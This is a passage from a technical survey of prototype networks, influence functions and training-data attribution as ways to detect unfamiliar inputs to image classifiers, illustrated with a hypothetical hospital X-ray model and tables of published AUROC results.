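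where $z$ ranges over the patch embeddings and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the result finite. As the distance grows, the fraction approaches 1 and the similarity approaches 0. One photo of a clay-colored sparrow had a similarity of 3.954 to the head of a clay-colored sparrow and 1.447 to the head of a Brewer's sparrow.

Each species has ten prototypes. At the start of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species. Training pulls at least one patch of each photo towards a prototype of the right species and pushes the photo's patches away from the prototypes of other species. It then moves each prototype onto the nearest patch embedding from a training photo of its species, so that each prototype is a real example the program can display.

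### A label without a match

ProtoPNet has to choose a label even when no prototype fits. Suppose that the hospital's X-ray classifier is a ProtoPNet with ten prototypes for effusion and ten for opacity, and that it still has the starting weights. Here are two invented scans:

| | Ordinary scan | Collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to effusion prototypes | 3.0 for one, 0.4 for nine | 0.4 for all ten |
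| Similarity to opacity prototypes | 0.4 for all ten | 0.1 for all ten |
| Raw score for effusion | 6.6 − 0.5 × 4.0 = 4.6 | 4.0 − 0.5 × 1.0 = 3.5 |
| Raw score for opacity | 4.0 − 0.5 × 6.6 = 0.7 | 1.0 − 0.5 × 4.0 = −1.0 |
| Softmax confidence in effusion | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| Highest similarity | 3.0 | 0.4 |

(With $\epsilon$ = 0.0001, similarities of 3.0, 0.4 and 0.1 correspond to squared distances of about 0.05, 2 and 9.5.)

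The collapsed-lung scan doesn't closely resemble any prototype, but its ten weak matches add up to slightly more confidence than the ordinary scan gets from one strong match. A rule that rejects any scan whose highest similarity is below 2 would keep the ordinary scan and reject the collapsed-lung scan. Softmax confidence would also catch some distant inputs, because a scan equally far from both sets of prototypes gets about 50% for each label. But it would miss distant scans whose weak matches mostly favor one label.

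Weak matches seem to be common in practice. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, trained ProtoPNet on the bird photos with 2,000 prototypes. For an average photo, about 1,350 of them had a similarity score more than a tenth as high as the strongest prototype's. A display of the top few prototypes would omit nearly all of these.

A rule based on the highest similarity can accept an image because a single patch closely matches a prototype. If one prototype shows a normal stretch of rib, for example, the rule may accept an image of a collapsed lung under normal ribs. Averaging several similarities, or comparing whole images, should make this less likely.

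### A student network with an outlier score

Chong, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Scalable and Unified Example-based Explanation and Outlier Detection*, did both. They start from an ordinary classifier, the "teacher", and train a "student" to imitate it using only similarities to a small set of whole training images. After each pass through the training data, the procedure swaps out the 30% of prototypes that contribute least to the predictions for random training images. The student's outlier score is

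$$o(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_{(i)}$$

where $u_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th highest similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1. A high score triggers the alarm, and the same top prototypes serve as the explanation.

The researchers used three datasets: LSUN (ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and classrooms), PCam (tissue images with or without a tumour) and 50 car models from Stanford Cars. To create outliers, they drew random strokes over ordinary images or gave them abnormal colours. For LSUN, they also used photos of flowers as outliers. The table gives AUROCs for the version of the student that compares images location by location.

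| Score | LSUN: flowers | LSUN: strokes | LSUN: colours | PCam: strokes | PCam: colours | Cars: strokes | Cars: colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's softmax confidence | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| ProtoPNet's softmax confidence | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Isolation forest | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Student, top 20 prototypes | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
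| Student, all prototypes | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.27 |

With the top 20 prototypes, the student beats the teacher's softmax confidence in six of the seven columns. But isolation forest, a general-purpose outlier detector from 2008 that offers no explanation, beats the student on all four tissue and car tests. Detectors that train on sample outliers can do better still. Outlier Exposure, trained on cars with strokes, reached 0.998 on recoloured cars.

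The result for recoloured tissue is worse than chance because the abnormally coloured images tended to be closer to their best prototypes than the normal images were to theirs. Averaging over all the prototypes raises the AUROC to 0.82, but lowers it for recoloured cars from 0.78 to 0.27. A developer would need to know what the outliers will look like before choosing between the two methods.

A version of the student can also have more accurate heatmaps but be worse at detecting unfamiliar images. On LSUN, the most accurate heatmaps of what the image and the prototype have in common came from a more complex version that uses attention. With the top 20 prototypes, its AUROC for flowers was only 0.91, compared with 0.99 for the simplest version, whose heatmaps were poorer than the teacher's.

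### Unusual reasons for a prediction

A prototype can also represent a typical set of reasons for a prediction. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) does this with prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), a method that works on an already trained classifier.

For each prediction, PCX calculates how much every neuron in a chosen layer contributed to the predicted label. It treats each neuron as a concept, such as "red colour" or "water", so the prediction becomes a list of contributions, $\nu$. PCX collects these lists for the training images of each class $k$ and fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to them:

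$$p^k(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i^k \, \mathcal{N}(\nu; \mu_i^k, \Sigma_i^k)$$

Each centre $\mu_i^k$ is a prototype, $\Sigma_i^k$ describes the spread around it, and $\lambda_i^k$ is its share of the mixture. The alarm goes off when $\log p^k(\nu)$ is too low for the predicted class. The display shows the differences $\nu - \mu_i^k$, so a person can see which concepts contributed more or less than usual. In one flamingo photo, water contributed more than usual and red colour less.

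Dreyer and colleagues tested the alarm on three networks for each of three training sets, using one Gaussian per class. The table gives the average AUROC over the networks and four foreign datasets. Energy combines all of a classifier's pre-softmax scores into one.

| Score | Birds (CUB-200) | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.920 | 0.855 | 0.959 |
| Energy | 0.874 | 0.895 | 0.996 |
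| Mahalanobis distance | 0.808 | 0.647 | 0.843 |
| PCX | 0.980 | 0.872 | 0.991 |

PCX leads clearly on birds and is a close second on the other two datasets. Part of its lead over Energy comes from one network, where Energy's score for LSUN scenes fell to 0.477, though it stayed near 1 on the other two networks.

Most of the foreign images were easy to reject, though. The bird classifiers were tested on rooms, landscapes, textures and ImageNet photos from which the researchers had removed the birds. A harder test used groups of related ImageNet animals, such as cats, and checked whether the usual pattern for one animal excluded its relatives. The AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.83 for the three networks. Using the strength of each neuron's response instead of its contribution gave at most 0.61, so contributions seem to be the better measure.

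A familiarity score can inherit a classifier's spurious associations. In one case, the network labeled a blurry LSUN scene "Windsor tie", and the score failed to flag it as unusual. Many of the training photos of ties had low resolution, so the network had learned to treat blur as evidence of a tie, and blur was typical of the class. The display at least made the cause visible. Similarly, the most characteristic concept for the "carton" class was a watermark that covered many of the training photos. A score like this would presumably rate a watermarked photo of something else as a fairly normal carton.

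PCX also flagged some correct predictions, on images of an ostrich behind a fence, a sleeping cat on a jaguar-print blanket and a bald eagle hanging as an exhibit in a room. These flags are reasonable as warnings of unfamiliar input but are false alarms as warnings of failure. Dreyer and colleagues chose the images as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often PCX flags correct predictions.

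### What a summary leaves out

Prototypes can require far fewer comparisons than a full neighbour search. Chong and colleagues' student model compares a new scene with 100 prototypes instead of 80,000 training images. The saving depends on the design, however. ProtoPNet makes 98,000 comparisons for each bird photo, matching 2,000 prototypes against 49 patches, while a search by whole-image embedding would need only about 5,900, one for each training photo. Sun and colleagues' neighbour search also worked nearly as well with a random 1% of ImageNet, so speed alone is a weak reason to learn prototypes.

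The better reason to use prototypes is that people can inspect them before the model is deployed. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, describe a skin lesion classifier in which one prototype represented coloured patches that appeared only in images of benign lesions. A developer who looks through the prototypes can find such a shortcut before it affects any patient, but only if people can recognise what the prototypes show. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) examined ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, and found that many prototypes were hard to identify on their own, especially for birds, where the viewer needs expert knowledge.

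Summarizing the training set with prototypes can hide rare cases. Suppose the hospital has 2,000 training scans with effusions, and 20 of them come from patients with a severely curved spine. A new scan of such a patient has 20 good matches in the full reference set, so its distance to the 10th neighbour is small. But ten prototypes have to cover all 2,000 scans, an average of 200 each, so training is unlikely to produce one for a group of 20. The new scan then looks unfamiliar, even if the model classifies it correctly. A neighbour search has the same problem when $k$ is too large. With $k$ = 50, at least 30 of the neighbours would be scans of patients with straighter spines.

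Dreyer and colleagues found a real case of this among the cartons. Some training photos showed cats sitting in boxes, and with few prototypes these formed a cluster of outliers. When the researchers added prototypes, the cats in boxes got one of their own. Using more prototypes also improved outlier detection in general. However, the prototypes varied more between subsets of the data, and estimates of the spread $\Sigma$ become unreliable when a prototype has few images assigned to it.

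If that estimate is too small, the prototype may be useless. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* notes that a very narrow Gaussian prototype may respond only to inputs that match its centre almost exactly.

That 2024 overview names outlier detection as a future use for such prototypes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey, describes two training methods. CIDER packs each class tightly around one prototype, while PALM gives each class several to capture more of its variety. Nobody has a general method for choosing how many prototypes to use.

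Choosing prototypes for their contribution to accuracy may also discard some that help detect unfamiliar inputs. When Chong and colleagues removed the least important 30% of prototypes from the simplest version of their student model, its accuracy on tissue images fell by only 0.7 percentage points. But when averaging over all the prototypes, its AUROC for detecting recoloured tissue fell from 0.82 to 0.58. The same pruning improved detection in some other tests, so its effect is hard to predict.

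### What the network counts as similar

Both the alarm and the display rely on similarity scores, which can be high without a visible resemblance or low despite one, contrary to what people tend to assume. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed this in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* with ProtoPNets trained on the bird photos, using three different underlying networks.

One experiment started with a correctly classified photo in which ProtoPNet had matched the bird's head to a prototype of a head. The experiment added noise too faint for a person to see, changing each pixel by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The noise was adjusted step by step to lower the prototype's similarity at the head and raise it somewhere else. ProtoPNet then matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than it had originally given the head, and still named the right species.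 Random noise is unlikely to do this, so the main risk to an alarm based on prototype similarity is someone deliberately trying to evade it.

In the other experiment, which involved no attacker, Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed the training photos of 100 of the 200 species, as might happen when data come from different sources. They then compared compressed and original versions of test photos of those species. The two versions look almost the same to a person, but the similarity to the best-matching prototype dropped sharply for the originals. Accuracy dropped too, which suggests that the network used traces of compression to recognize the species.

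This is arguably worse for a display than for an alarm. An alarm based on similarity would tend to flag the original photos, and the lower accuracy means those flags would be reasonable. A person looking at the same photos would see a bird's wing next to a very similar wing, with nothing to explain the low score. A radiologist would have the same difficulty if most of the hospital's effusion scans came from a clinic that compresses its files.

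Hoffmann and colleagues found that training on altered images makes ProtoPNet more robust but somewhat less accurate. Other researchers have changed the design. *This Probably Looks Exactly Like That* (2024) uses an invertible network, which can turn any embedding back into an image, so a person can see what a prototype represents without relying on the nearest training patch. *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also reconstructs the input from its embedding. A poor reconstruction may therefore reveal that an image is unfamiliar even when its embedding is close to a prototype.

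### What newer designs have fixed

Schlinge and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with two later designs: ProtoPool, in which classes share prototypes, and PIP-Net. They made small changes to the brightness, contrast and colour of test images, added slight noise, blur and compression, and measured how much the similarities changed. PIP-Net was the most stable. It is trained on two altered versions of each image and rewarded for assigning the same patch to the same prototype in both. It was also the most accurate on all four datasets, with 74% on birds against 70% for ProtoPNet.

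Newer training methods have reduced the sensitivity to small changes, but this test was gentler than Hoffmann and colleagues'. The compression was mild and wasn't tied to particular classes during training. If it were, PIP-Net might still learn to use compression as a clue.

Prototypes are still hard to interpret. In all three designs, a prototype that seemed to represent one clear thing in a single image usually corresponded to several different things across the test set. None of the 22 metrics Schlinge and colleagues used measures whether low similarity identifies unfamiliar inputs.

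Elhadri and colleagues reviewed 53 papers published between 2019 and 2025 and found many proposed fixes for prototype networks. Some designs show several training patches for each prototype, separate colour from shape, or let users remove misleading prototypes. But researchers mostly test these networks on balanced, familiar data, and the networks are often overconfident on out-of-distribution inputs. The review found no work on safety and use in practice, which was one of its categories.

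PIP-Net's ability to abstain is the repair most relevant to an alarm. Its class weights are never negative, so if no relevant prototype is present, every class gets a score near zero and the system can decline to answer. However, PIP-Net applies softmax across the prototypes at each patch, so a patch's similarities always add up to 1, even when the patch is unfamiliar. Abstaining works only if an unfamiliar patch's similarities are spread thinly across prototypes or fall on prototypes that no class uses. The second case is possible, since only 858 of the 2,048 prototypes were in use in Schlinge and colleagues' bird experiment, but nothing in the training they describe steers unfamiliar patches towards the unused ones.

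## Training-data attribution as a measure of familiarity

Neighbours and prototypes show which known cases a new input resembles, whereas training-data attribution estimates how the model's output would change if a particular training item were missing. The direct method is to delete the item, retrain the model and compare the outputs. A hospital with 10,000 training X-rays would have to retrain its model 10,000 times to measure the effect of each one.

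Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the effect from a single trained model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them to neural networks. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to reduce its loss, which measures how badly the outputs fit the labels. The influence of a training item $z$ on the loss for a new input $z'$ is

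$$\mathcal{I}(z, z') = -\nabla L(z')^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

- $\nabla L(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on the training item. It measures how strongly the item pulls on each parameter. An item that the model already fits almost perfectly barely pulls at all.
- $H$ is the Hessian, which describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the parameters move. Its inverse turns the pull into an actual movement, which is large in directions where the other training items offer little resistance.
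- $\nabla L(z')$ converts that movement into a change in the loss on the new input.

A negative value means that giving $z$ more weight in training would lower the loss on the new input, so the item helps, while a positive value means it hurts. Removing one of $n$ items lowers its weight by $1/n$, which changes the loss by about $-\mathcal{I}/n$. A warning system doesn't have the correct label for a new scan, so it has to use the loss on the label the model chose, or replace $\nabla L(z')$ with the gradient of the output itself.

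The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so in a large network it is too big to invert directly. It may also have no inverse, because training often stops before the loss reaches a minimum. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) review the usual remedies in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, which are to approximate the Hessian and add a small constant along its diagonal (damping). They also note that in neural networks, influence estimates can differ from the results of actual retraining.

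### Influence without resemblance

Koh and Liang compared influence with plain similarity in a simple classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s. Similarity alone predicted influence poorly because it ignores how badly the model fits a training item and how much the other training items limit that item's effect on the model. One correctly labeled training image of a 7 made the model less likely to label a test image of a 7 correctly. The two images were very different as inputs to the model. In another test, a training photo of a dog helped a network recognize a fish.

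Influence and similarity overlap, though. *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels* (2018) shows that finding the most influential training item can be rewritten as finding the nearest one in a space defined by the model's gradients. Two items are close in that space if training on them would change the model's parameters in the same way, whether or not they look alike to a person.

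Influence scores can have some of the same problems as embeddings. Li and colleagues' network gave dogs and cats overlapping embeddings. If a dog and a cat have the same embedding, they get the same output, and their last-layer gradients are identical when the loss uses the predicted label. An influence score computed from the last layer alone is therefore the same for both. Gradients from earlier layers might differ, but including them makes the Hessian much larger.

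### Influence grows under extrapolation

It is tempting to assume that an unfamiliar input is one for which no training item matters much. A small regression shows why this can be backwards. Suppose that a model predicts $y = \theta x$, a straight line through the origin, and has three training items with inputs 1, 2 and 3. Least squares gives the slope

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2} = \frac{y_1 + 2y_2 + 3y_3}{14}$$

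so the prediction at a new input $x$ is

$$\hat\theta x = \sum_i \frac{x \, x_i}{14} \, y_i$$

Each training label gets a weight of $x$ times its own input, divided by 14.

| | Prediction at $x = 2$ | Prediction at $x = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the label at input 1 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Weight of the label at input 2 | 0.29 | 1.43 |
| Weight of the label at input 3 | 0.43 | 2.14 |
| Sum of squared weights | 0.29 | 7.1 |

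If the labels contain independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the prediction is $\sigma^2$ times the sum of squared weights, or $\sigma^2 x^2/14$. The prediction at 10 therefore has 25 times the variance of the prediction at 2. Each training item's greater influence at 10 makes the prediction less reliable, because an error in any label shifts it more.

In this model, $x = 0$ is the only input where no training item affects the prediction, which is 0 whatever the labels are. That input is also outside the training range, but the variance there is zero because the model's form fixes the prediction. If the true line crosses the vertical axis at 5, the prediction is wrong by 5, and the score does not reflect this error. Influence measures how much a prediction depends on the training labels, assuming the model's form is right, and it can't test that assumption.

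Other models behave in the opposite way. If a model sums bumps centred on the training items, and each bump fades with distance, all the weights are close to zero far from the data. A developer needs to know which behaviour to expect before deciding whether high or low influence should trigger a warning.

A display that ranks the training items, or gives each one's percentage share, can also hide the warning, because it would look identical for the predictions at $x = 2$ and $x = 10$. In both cases the weights are in the proportions 1 to 2 to 3, and the item at 3 is the most influential, even though at $x = 2$ another item has exactly the same input as the new one. Only the size of the weights shows that the prediction at $x = 10$ is an extrapolation.

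### Reliability scores built from influence

Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Can You Trust This Prediction?*, turned this idea into a score called resampling uncertainty estimation (RUE). It imitates the bootstrap, a standard statistical method that draws new training sets from the original one with replacement, so that some items appear twice and others not at all. The bootstrap then retrains the model on each set and measures how much the predictions vary. RUE skips the retraining and uses influence functions to estimate where the parameters would have ended up. With many training items, its score is approximately

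$$\hat\sigma^2(x) \approx \sum_i r_i^2 \left[ \nabla f(x)^\top H^{-1} \nabla f(x_i) \right]^2$$

where $f$ is the model's output, $r_i$ is its error on training item $i$, and $H$ is now the Hessian of the total loss instead of the average. In the regression, the square brackets contain the weight $x \, x_i / 14$. RUE's score is therefore the same sum of squared weights, except that each item's own squared error replaces the common noise variance. If the training labels are 3, 2 and 7, the fitted slope is 2 and the errors are 1, 2 and 1 in size. The score is then about 0.5 at $x = 2$ and 13 at $x = 10$.

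A score can therefore be high because the prediction is very sensitive to the training data, or because it depends on training items that the model fits badly. Distance to the nearest neighbour roughly captures sensitivity but ignores how well the model fits those items.

Schulam and Saria tested RUE on eight regression datasets, including house prices and concrete strength, using a small network with 50 hidden units. The task was to identify predictions that missed the true value by more than a given tolerance. On most datasets and at most tolerances, RUE did better than a score based on how densely the training inputs cluster around the new one. But it didn't always do well in absolute terms, and no method exceeded an AUROC of 0.56 on data from a power plant. *Discriminative Jackknife* (2020) extends the approach by using higher-order influence functions to give each prediction an uncertainty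 interval, and tests whether these intervals identify the worst 10% of errors on four similar datasets.

These results are encouraging for failure detection, but Schulam and Saria split each dataset at random, so the test inputs came from the same source as the training data. They therefore didn't test how the score responds to a new machine or a new disease.

### Questions the training data leave open

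RUE is hard to apply when the training data don't determine all the parameters. Suppose the two features of every training input are equal, as in (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and the model predicts $\theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$. Only the sum $\theta_1 + \theta_2$ affects the training loss, so raising one parameter and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change the loss. As a result, the Hessian, which RUE has to invert, has no inverse. But for a new input of (2, 0) the prediction is $2\theta_1$, which the training data don't determine.

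Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, use the flat directions as the warning. Their score is

$$\mathcal{E}_m(x) = \lVert U_m^\top \nabla f(x) \rVert$$

where the columns of $U_m$ are the directions left after removing the $m$ in which the training loss curves most. The score measures how much the prediction could change without making the model fit its training data any worse. In the example it equals $|x_1 - x_2|/\sqrt{2}$, which is 0 at (2, 2) and 1.4 at (2, 0).

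The local-ensemble score is also 0 at (10, 10), where noise in the training labels makes the prediction just as uncertain as in the one-feature regression at 10. So the score detects inputs for which the training data don't determine a prediction, while influence-based variance detects inputs for which they do, but the prediction magnifies the noise in the labels. A system would need both measures to detect both kinds of input.

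Madras and colleagues tested the score on tabular data in which some features were strongly related during training but not afterwards. The score beat three nearest-neighbour distances. A harder test used photos of celebrities. In one version, the network was trained to tell men from women using photos in which every man wore glasses and no woman did. The pattern was reversed in half of the test photos. The other versions used hats instead of glasses, or had the network predict whether the dataset labelled a face "attractive". The table gives AUROCs for detecting the reversed photos.

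| Score | Sex, glasses | Sex, hats | Attractive, glasses | Attractive, hats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Nearest neighbour, final hidden layer | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Local ensembles, gradient of the loss | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Local ensembles, gradient of the prediction | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| *Network's error rate on reversed photos* | *98%* | *96%* | *90%* | *93%* |

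The networks got at least 90% of the reversed photos wrong, so they were outside their competence. Yet for the "attractive" label, no score exceeded 0.58. Which version of the local-ensemble score does better also depends on the label, and a developer who doesn't know what the network will get wrong has no obvious way to choose between them. Nearest-neighbour distance probably fails because the network mainly learned to look for glasses or hats, so it treats a man without glasses as similar to the women.

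A small $m$ makes the score too sensitive to unseen data and a large $m$ makes it too insensitive, according to *Detecting underdetermination in parameterized quantum circuits* (2025), which applies the same score to quantum models.

### High-loss items crowd the rankings

The scores above add up contributions from the whole training set, but an explanation usually shows only the few most influential items. In deep networks, these items are often the same from one prediction to the next. A likely reason, based on the influence formula, is that items with a high loss tend to have large gradients and therefore a large influence on many predictions.

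Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024), in *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers*, examined this with a classifier of dogs and fish. The training images that appeared most often in explanations usually had high losses, and even people would find some of them hard to classify. The researchers measured four properties of the explanations:

- Relevance is the average similarity between the new input and the items in its explanation.
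- Active domain is the number of different training items that ever appear in an explanation, divided by the size of the training set.
- Overlap is the number of items that two explanations share, divided by the number that appear in either.
- Correctness uses a rule that the researchers planted in the training data, such as labelling all French text messages as spam. It is the share of items in an explanation that the rule covers, when the rule also covers the new input.

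The table gives results for explanations of ten items. Datamodels trains many models on random subsets of the data and learns how each item's presence affects the output. Relative influence penalizes items that affect everything.

| Method | Relevance | Active domain | Overlap | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| Datamodels | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
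| Relative influence | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

(The active-domain figures are only good for comparing methods. They shrink as explanations get longer, which shouldn't happen under the definition, because a top-ten list contains the top two.)

An overlap of 0.16 means that two explanations for unrelated images typically share nearly three of their ten items. This is bad for a display, because items that appear regardless of the input can't show whether the input is unfamiliar. Relative influence removes most of this overlap, but its correctness drops to 0.30. Messages that follow or break the planted rule tend to have high losses, so the method suppresses the items that explain the prediction.

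High-loss items are less of a problem when the goal is to flag unreliable predictions. RUE deliberately gives them more weight, because a prediction that depends on badly fitted items deserves less trust. These items can therefore improve a score even if they spoil a ranking.

Errors in the estimates can also make rankings wrong. In the regression with labels 3, 2 and 7, the influence function estimates that deleting the item with input 2 would change the slope by 0.29 and deleting the item with input 3 would change it by 0.21. Refitting the line gives changes of 0.4 and 0.6, which reverses the order. The estimates are wrong because the formula treats the Hessian as fixed, although deleting the item with input 3 would remove 9 of its 14 units.

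### Another seed, another ranking

The random seed, a number that determines a neural network's starting parameters and the order in which it sees the data, makes training partly a matter of chance. Two runs on the same data with different seeds produce different models. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) changed the starting parameters, the data order and the batch size one at a time, and found influence scores very sensitive to all three. *f-INE* (2025) found similar inconsistencies and proposes treating influence as a hypothesis test of whether an item's effect stands out from the randomness of training.

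*dattri* (2024), a software library for attribution, includes a benchmark on which the overall accuracy of most attribution methods varied little across five seeds. Both findings can be true, because a method may be about equally accurate for each of five models while ranking the training items differently for each. The benchmark result is useful to an auditor who wants to know how well attribution works on average, but it doesn't reassure a radiologist looking at one list of influential X-rays, since the list might have been different if the hospital had trained the same classifier with a different seed.

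In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue that the definition of influence should include this randomness. They treat the model's output as a random variable, $X$ when training includes the item and $Y$ when it doesn't. They then compare the two distributions by the difference in means $\mathbb{E}(X) - \mathbb{E}(Y)$, the increase in variance $\mathrm{Var}(Y) - \mathrm{Var}(X)$ when the item is removed, or a distance between the whole distributions.

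The training item that ranks as most influential can depend on whether influence is measured by the change in the average prediction or by the change in disagreement between retrained models. In a regression with one input, removing one training item shifted the average prediction the most. Removing the item next to it shifted the average only modestly but made the retrained models disagree sharply. Ordinary influence would rate this second item as fairly unimportant, although it kept the models in agreement. Its effect on agreement is arguably more useful for a warning, because it identifies a region where the model's competence depends on very little data. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also found handwritten digits whose removal changed the variance a lot and the mean only slightly, and confirmed the effect by retraining.

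The randomness also affects influence-based alarms. Jain and Bates (2025) found in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* that, on four datasets including skin lesions and news articles, the choice of training data produced on average only 0.2 to 0.55 times as much uncertainty as the seed. When they used influence functions to imitate the bootstrap for a single digit classifier, much as RUE does, the resulting uncertainty was about a tenth of that from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network and measures how much the output varies. They suspect the influence-based estimate is so small because it starts from a single trained model and misses the effect of the seed.

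If the estimate still ranked inputs in the right order, its small size wouldn't be a problem for an alarm, because a hospital could lower the threshold. The two estimates were correlated, but the missing part could still change which scans look most uncertain.

### From uncertainty back to attribution

All of these methods use influence to estimate uncertainty, while *DAUNCE* (Pan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) does the reverse. It fine-tunes many slightly different versions of a model and records each version's loss on every item. It then uses the covariance between the losses on a training item and a new input as the attribution score, because losses that rise and fall together across versions mean that the two depend on the same parameters.

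The regression shows why this works. If the labels were drawn again and again with fresh noise, the fitted slope would vary, and the predictions at $x$ and at a training input $x_i$ would have a covariance of

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\theta x, \hat\theta x_i) = \sigma^2 \, \frac{x \, x_i}{14}$$

This is the weight of label $i$ multiplied by the noise variance. Replacing $x_i$ with $x$ gives $\sigma^2 x^2/14$, the variance of the prediction at $x$. Attribution therefore measures how much uncertainty the prediction at $x$ shares with the prediction at a training item.

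On CIFAR-10 photos, DAUNCE predicted the effect of retraining on different subsets of the data better than two popular methods that compress the gradients. Pan and colleagues also applied it to large language models. They got better results by replacing covariance with correlation, which divides out how much each item's loss varies and so stops items with large gradients from dominating. But correlation also discards the size of the effect, which was the only sign of extrapolation in the regression.

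### Attribution to a trusted set

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use shared variation directly as an alarm. Their reference set is a trusted set, a collection of inputs on which the model is known to work normally. These inputs needn't come from the training data. For the hospital's classifier, the method would work like this:

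1. Starting from the trained parameters, nudge them at random many times. Each step also follows the loss on a separate batch of ordinary scans and pulls the parameters back towards their trained values, so the classifier never changes much.
2. After each nudge, record the loss on every trusted scan and on the new scan, using the labels that the classifier originally gave them.
3. Calculate the correlation between the new scan's losses and each trusted scan's losses.
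4. Average the correlations, and flag the new scan if the average is too low.

Here are invented losses for three scans after four nudges:

| Scan | Nudge 1 | Nudge 2 | Nudge 3 | Nudge 4 | Correlation with trusted scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | |
| New, ordinary | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| New, collapsed lung | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.18 |

The small weight changes that raise the loss on the trusted scan also raise it on the ordinary one, which suggests that the classifier processes both in the same way. The loss on the collapsed-lung scan responds to different changes. The covariance behind these correlations is approximately a damped influence function. The sampling technique comes from *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) and avoids inverting the Hessian.

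Lyons Keenan and colleagues developed the method mainly to catch deliberate tampering, but they also tested it on ordinary OOD images from the OpenOOD benchmark. For this test, they recorded how much the classifier's full set of probabilities changed after each nudge, instead of the loss on one label. The table gives AUROCs.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | CIFAR-100, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, far-OOD |
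|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted set, one input at a time | 0.865 | 0.904 | 0.797 | 0.811 |
| Trusted set, all inputs together | 0.852 | 0.939 | 0.769 | 0.862 |
| $k$-th-neighbour distance | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 |

When the method scores inputs one at a time, it does worse than neighbour distance in every column and beats softmax confidence in only one. A version that needs all the test images first, and also compares them with each other, does best on far-OOD images but worst on near-OOD ones. A hospital would usually want an answer for each scan as it arrives and worries most about near-OOD cases, so neither version is an obvious improvement for natural shift.

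The one-at-a-time version used concordance, which, unlike ordinary correlation, also falls when two sets of values differ in average or spread. In the regression, nudging the slope changes every prediction in proportion to its input, so the changes at $x = 10$ correlate perfectly with those at a trusted input of 2, and ordinary correlation would give no warning. But the output moves five times as far at 10. If the nudges follow a normal distribution around the fitted slope, and the method records the shift in the predicted distribution as in the OOD test, the concordance between the two inputs is only about 0.05.

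The method is also slow. With 2,000 nudges it took about 120 milliseconds per image on a high-end graphics processor. With 250 nudges it took about 15 milliseconds and gave similar results in the tampering tests. For a language model with about 2 billion parameters it took 12 seconds per input, compared with roughly 0.1 seconds for methods that examine the embeddings. These times come from processing many inputs together. To check scans one by one, a hospital would have to store hundreds of nudged copies of its classifier or regenerate them for each scan. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and applying theirs only to the inputs it flags.

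The trusted set can be small. In one of the tampering tests, 50 images were enough for an AUROC of 0.988, but that doesn't show how many a hospital would need to detect natural shift. Choosing the images is harder, because the classifier has to be right about them for the right reasons. If it has learned to rely on the hospital tag, and the trusted scans carry the tag too, a new scan with the tag will respond to the nudges as they do. The method would then treat the shortcut as normal behaviour and accept the prediction.

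## How example-based signals compare with uncertainty estimates

Distances, prototype similarities and influence scores all depend on a reference set of known cases, whereas an uncertainty estimate uses only the model's outputs, or how much they change between slightly different versions of the model. If uncertainty estimates were enough to show when a classifier is outside its competence, a hospital could do without a reference set.

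### From softmax confidence to deep ensembles

Softmax confidence considers only the top label. Entropy uses all the probabilities:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

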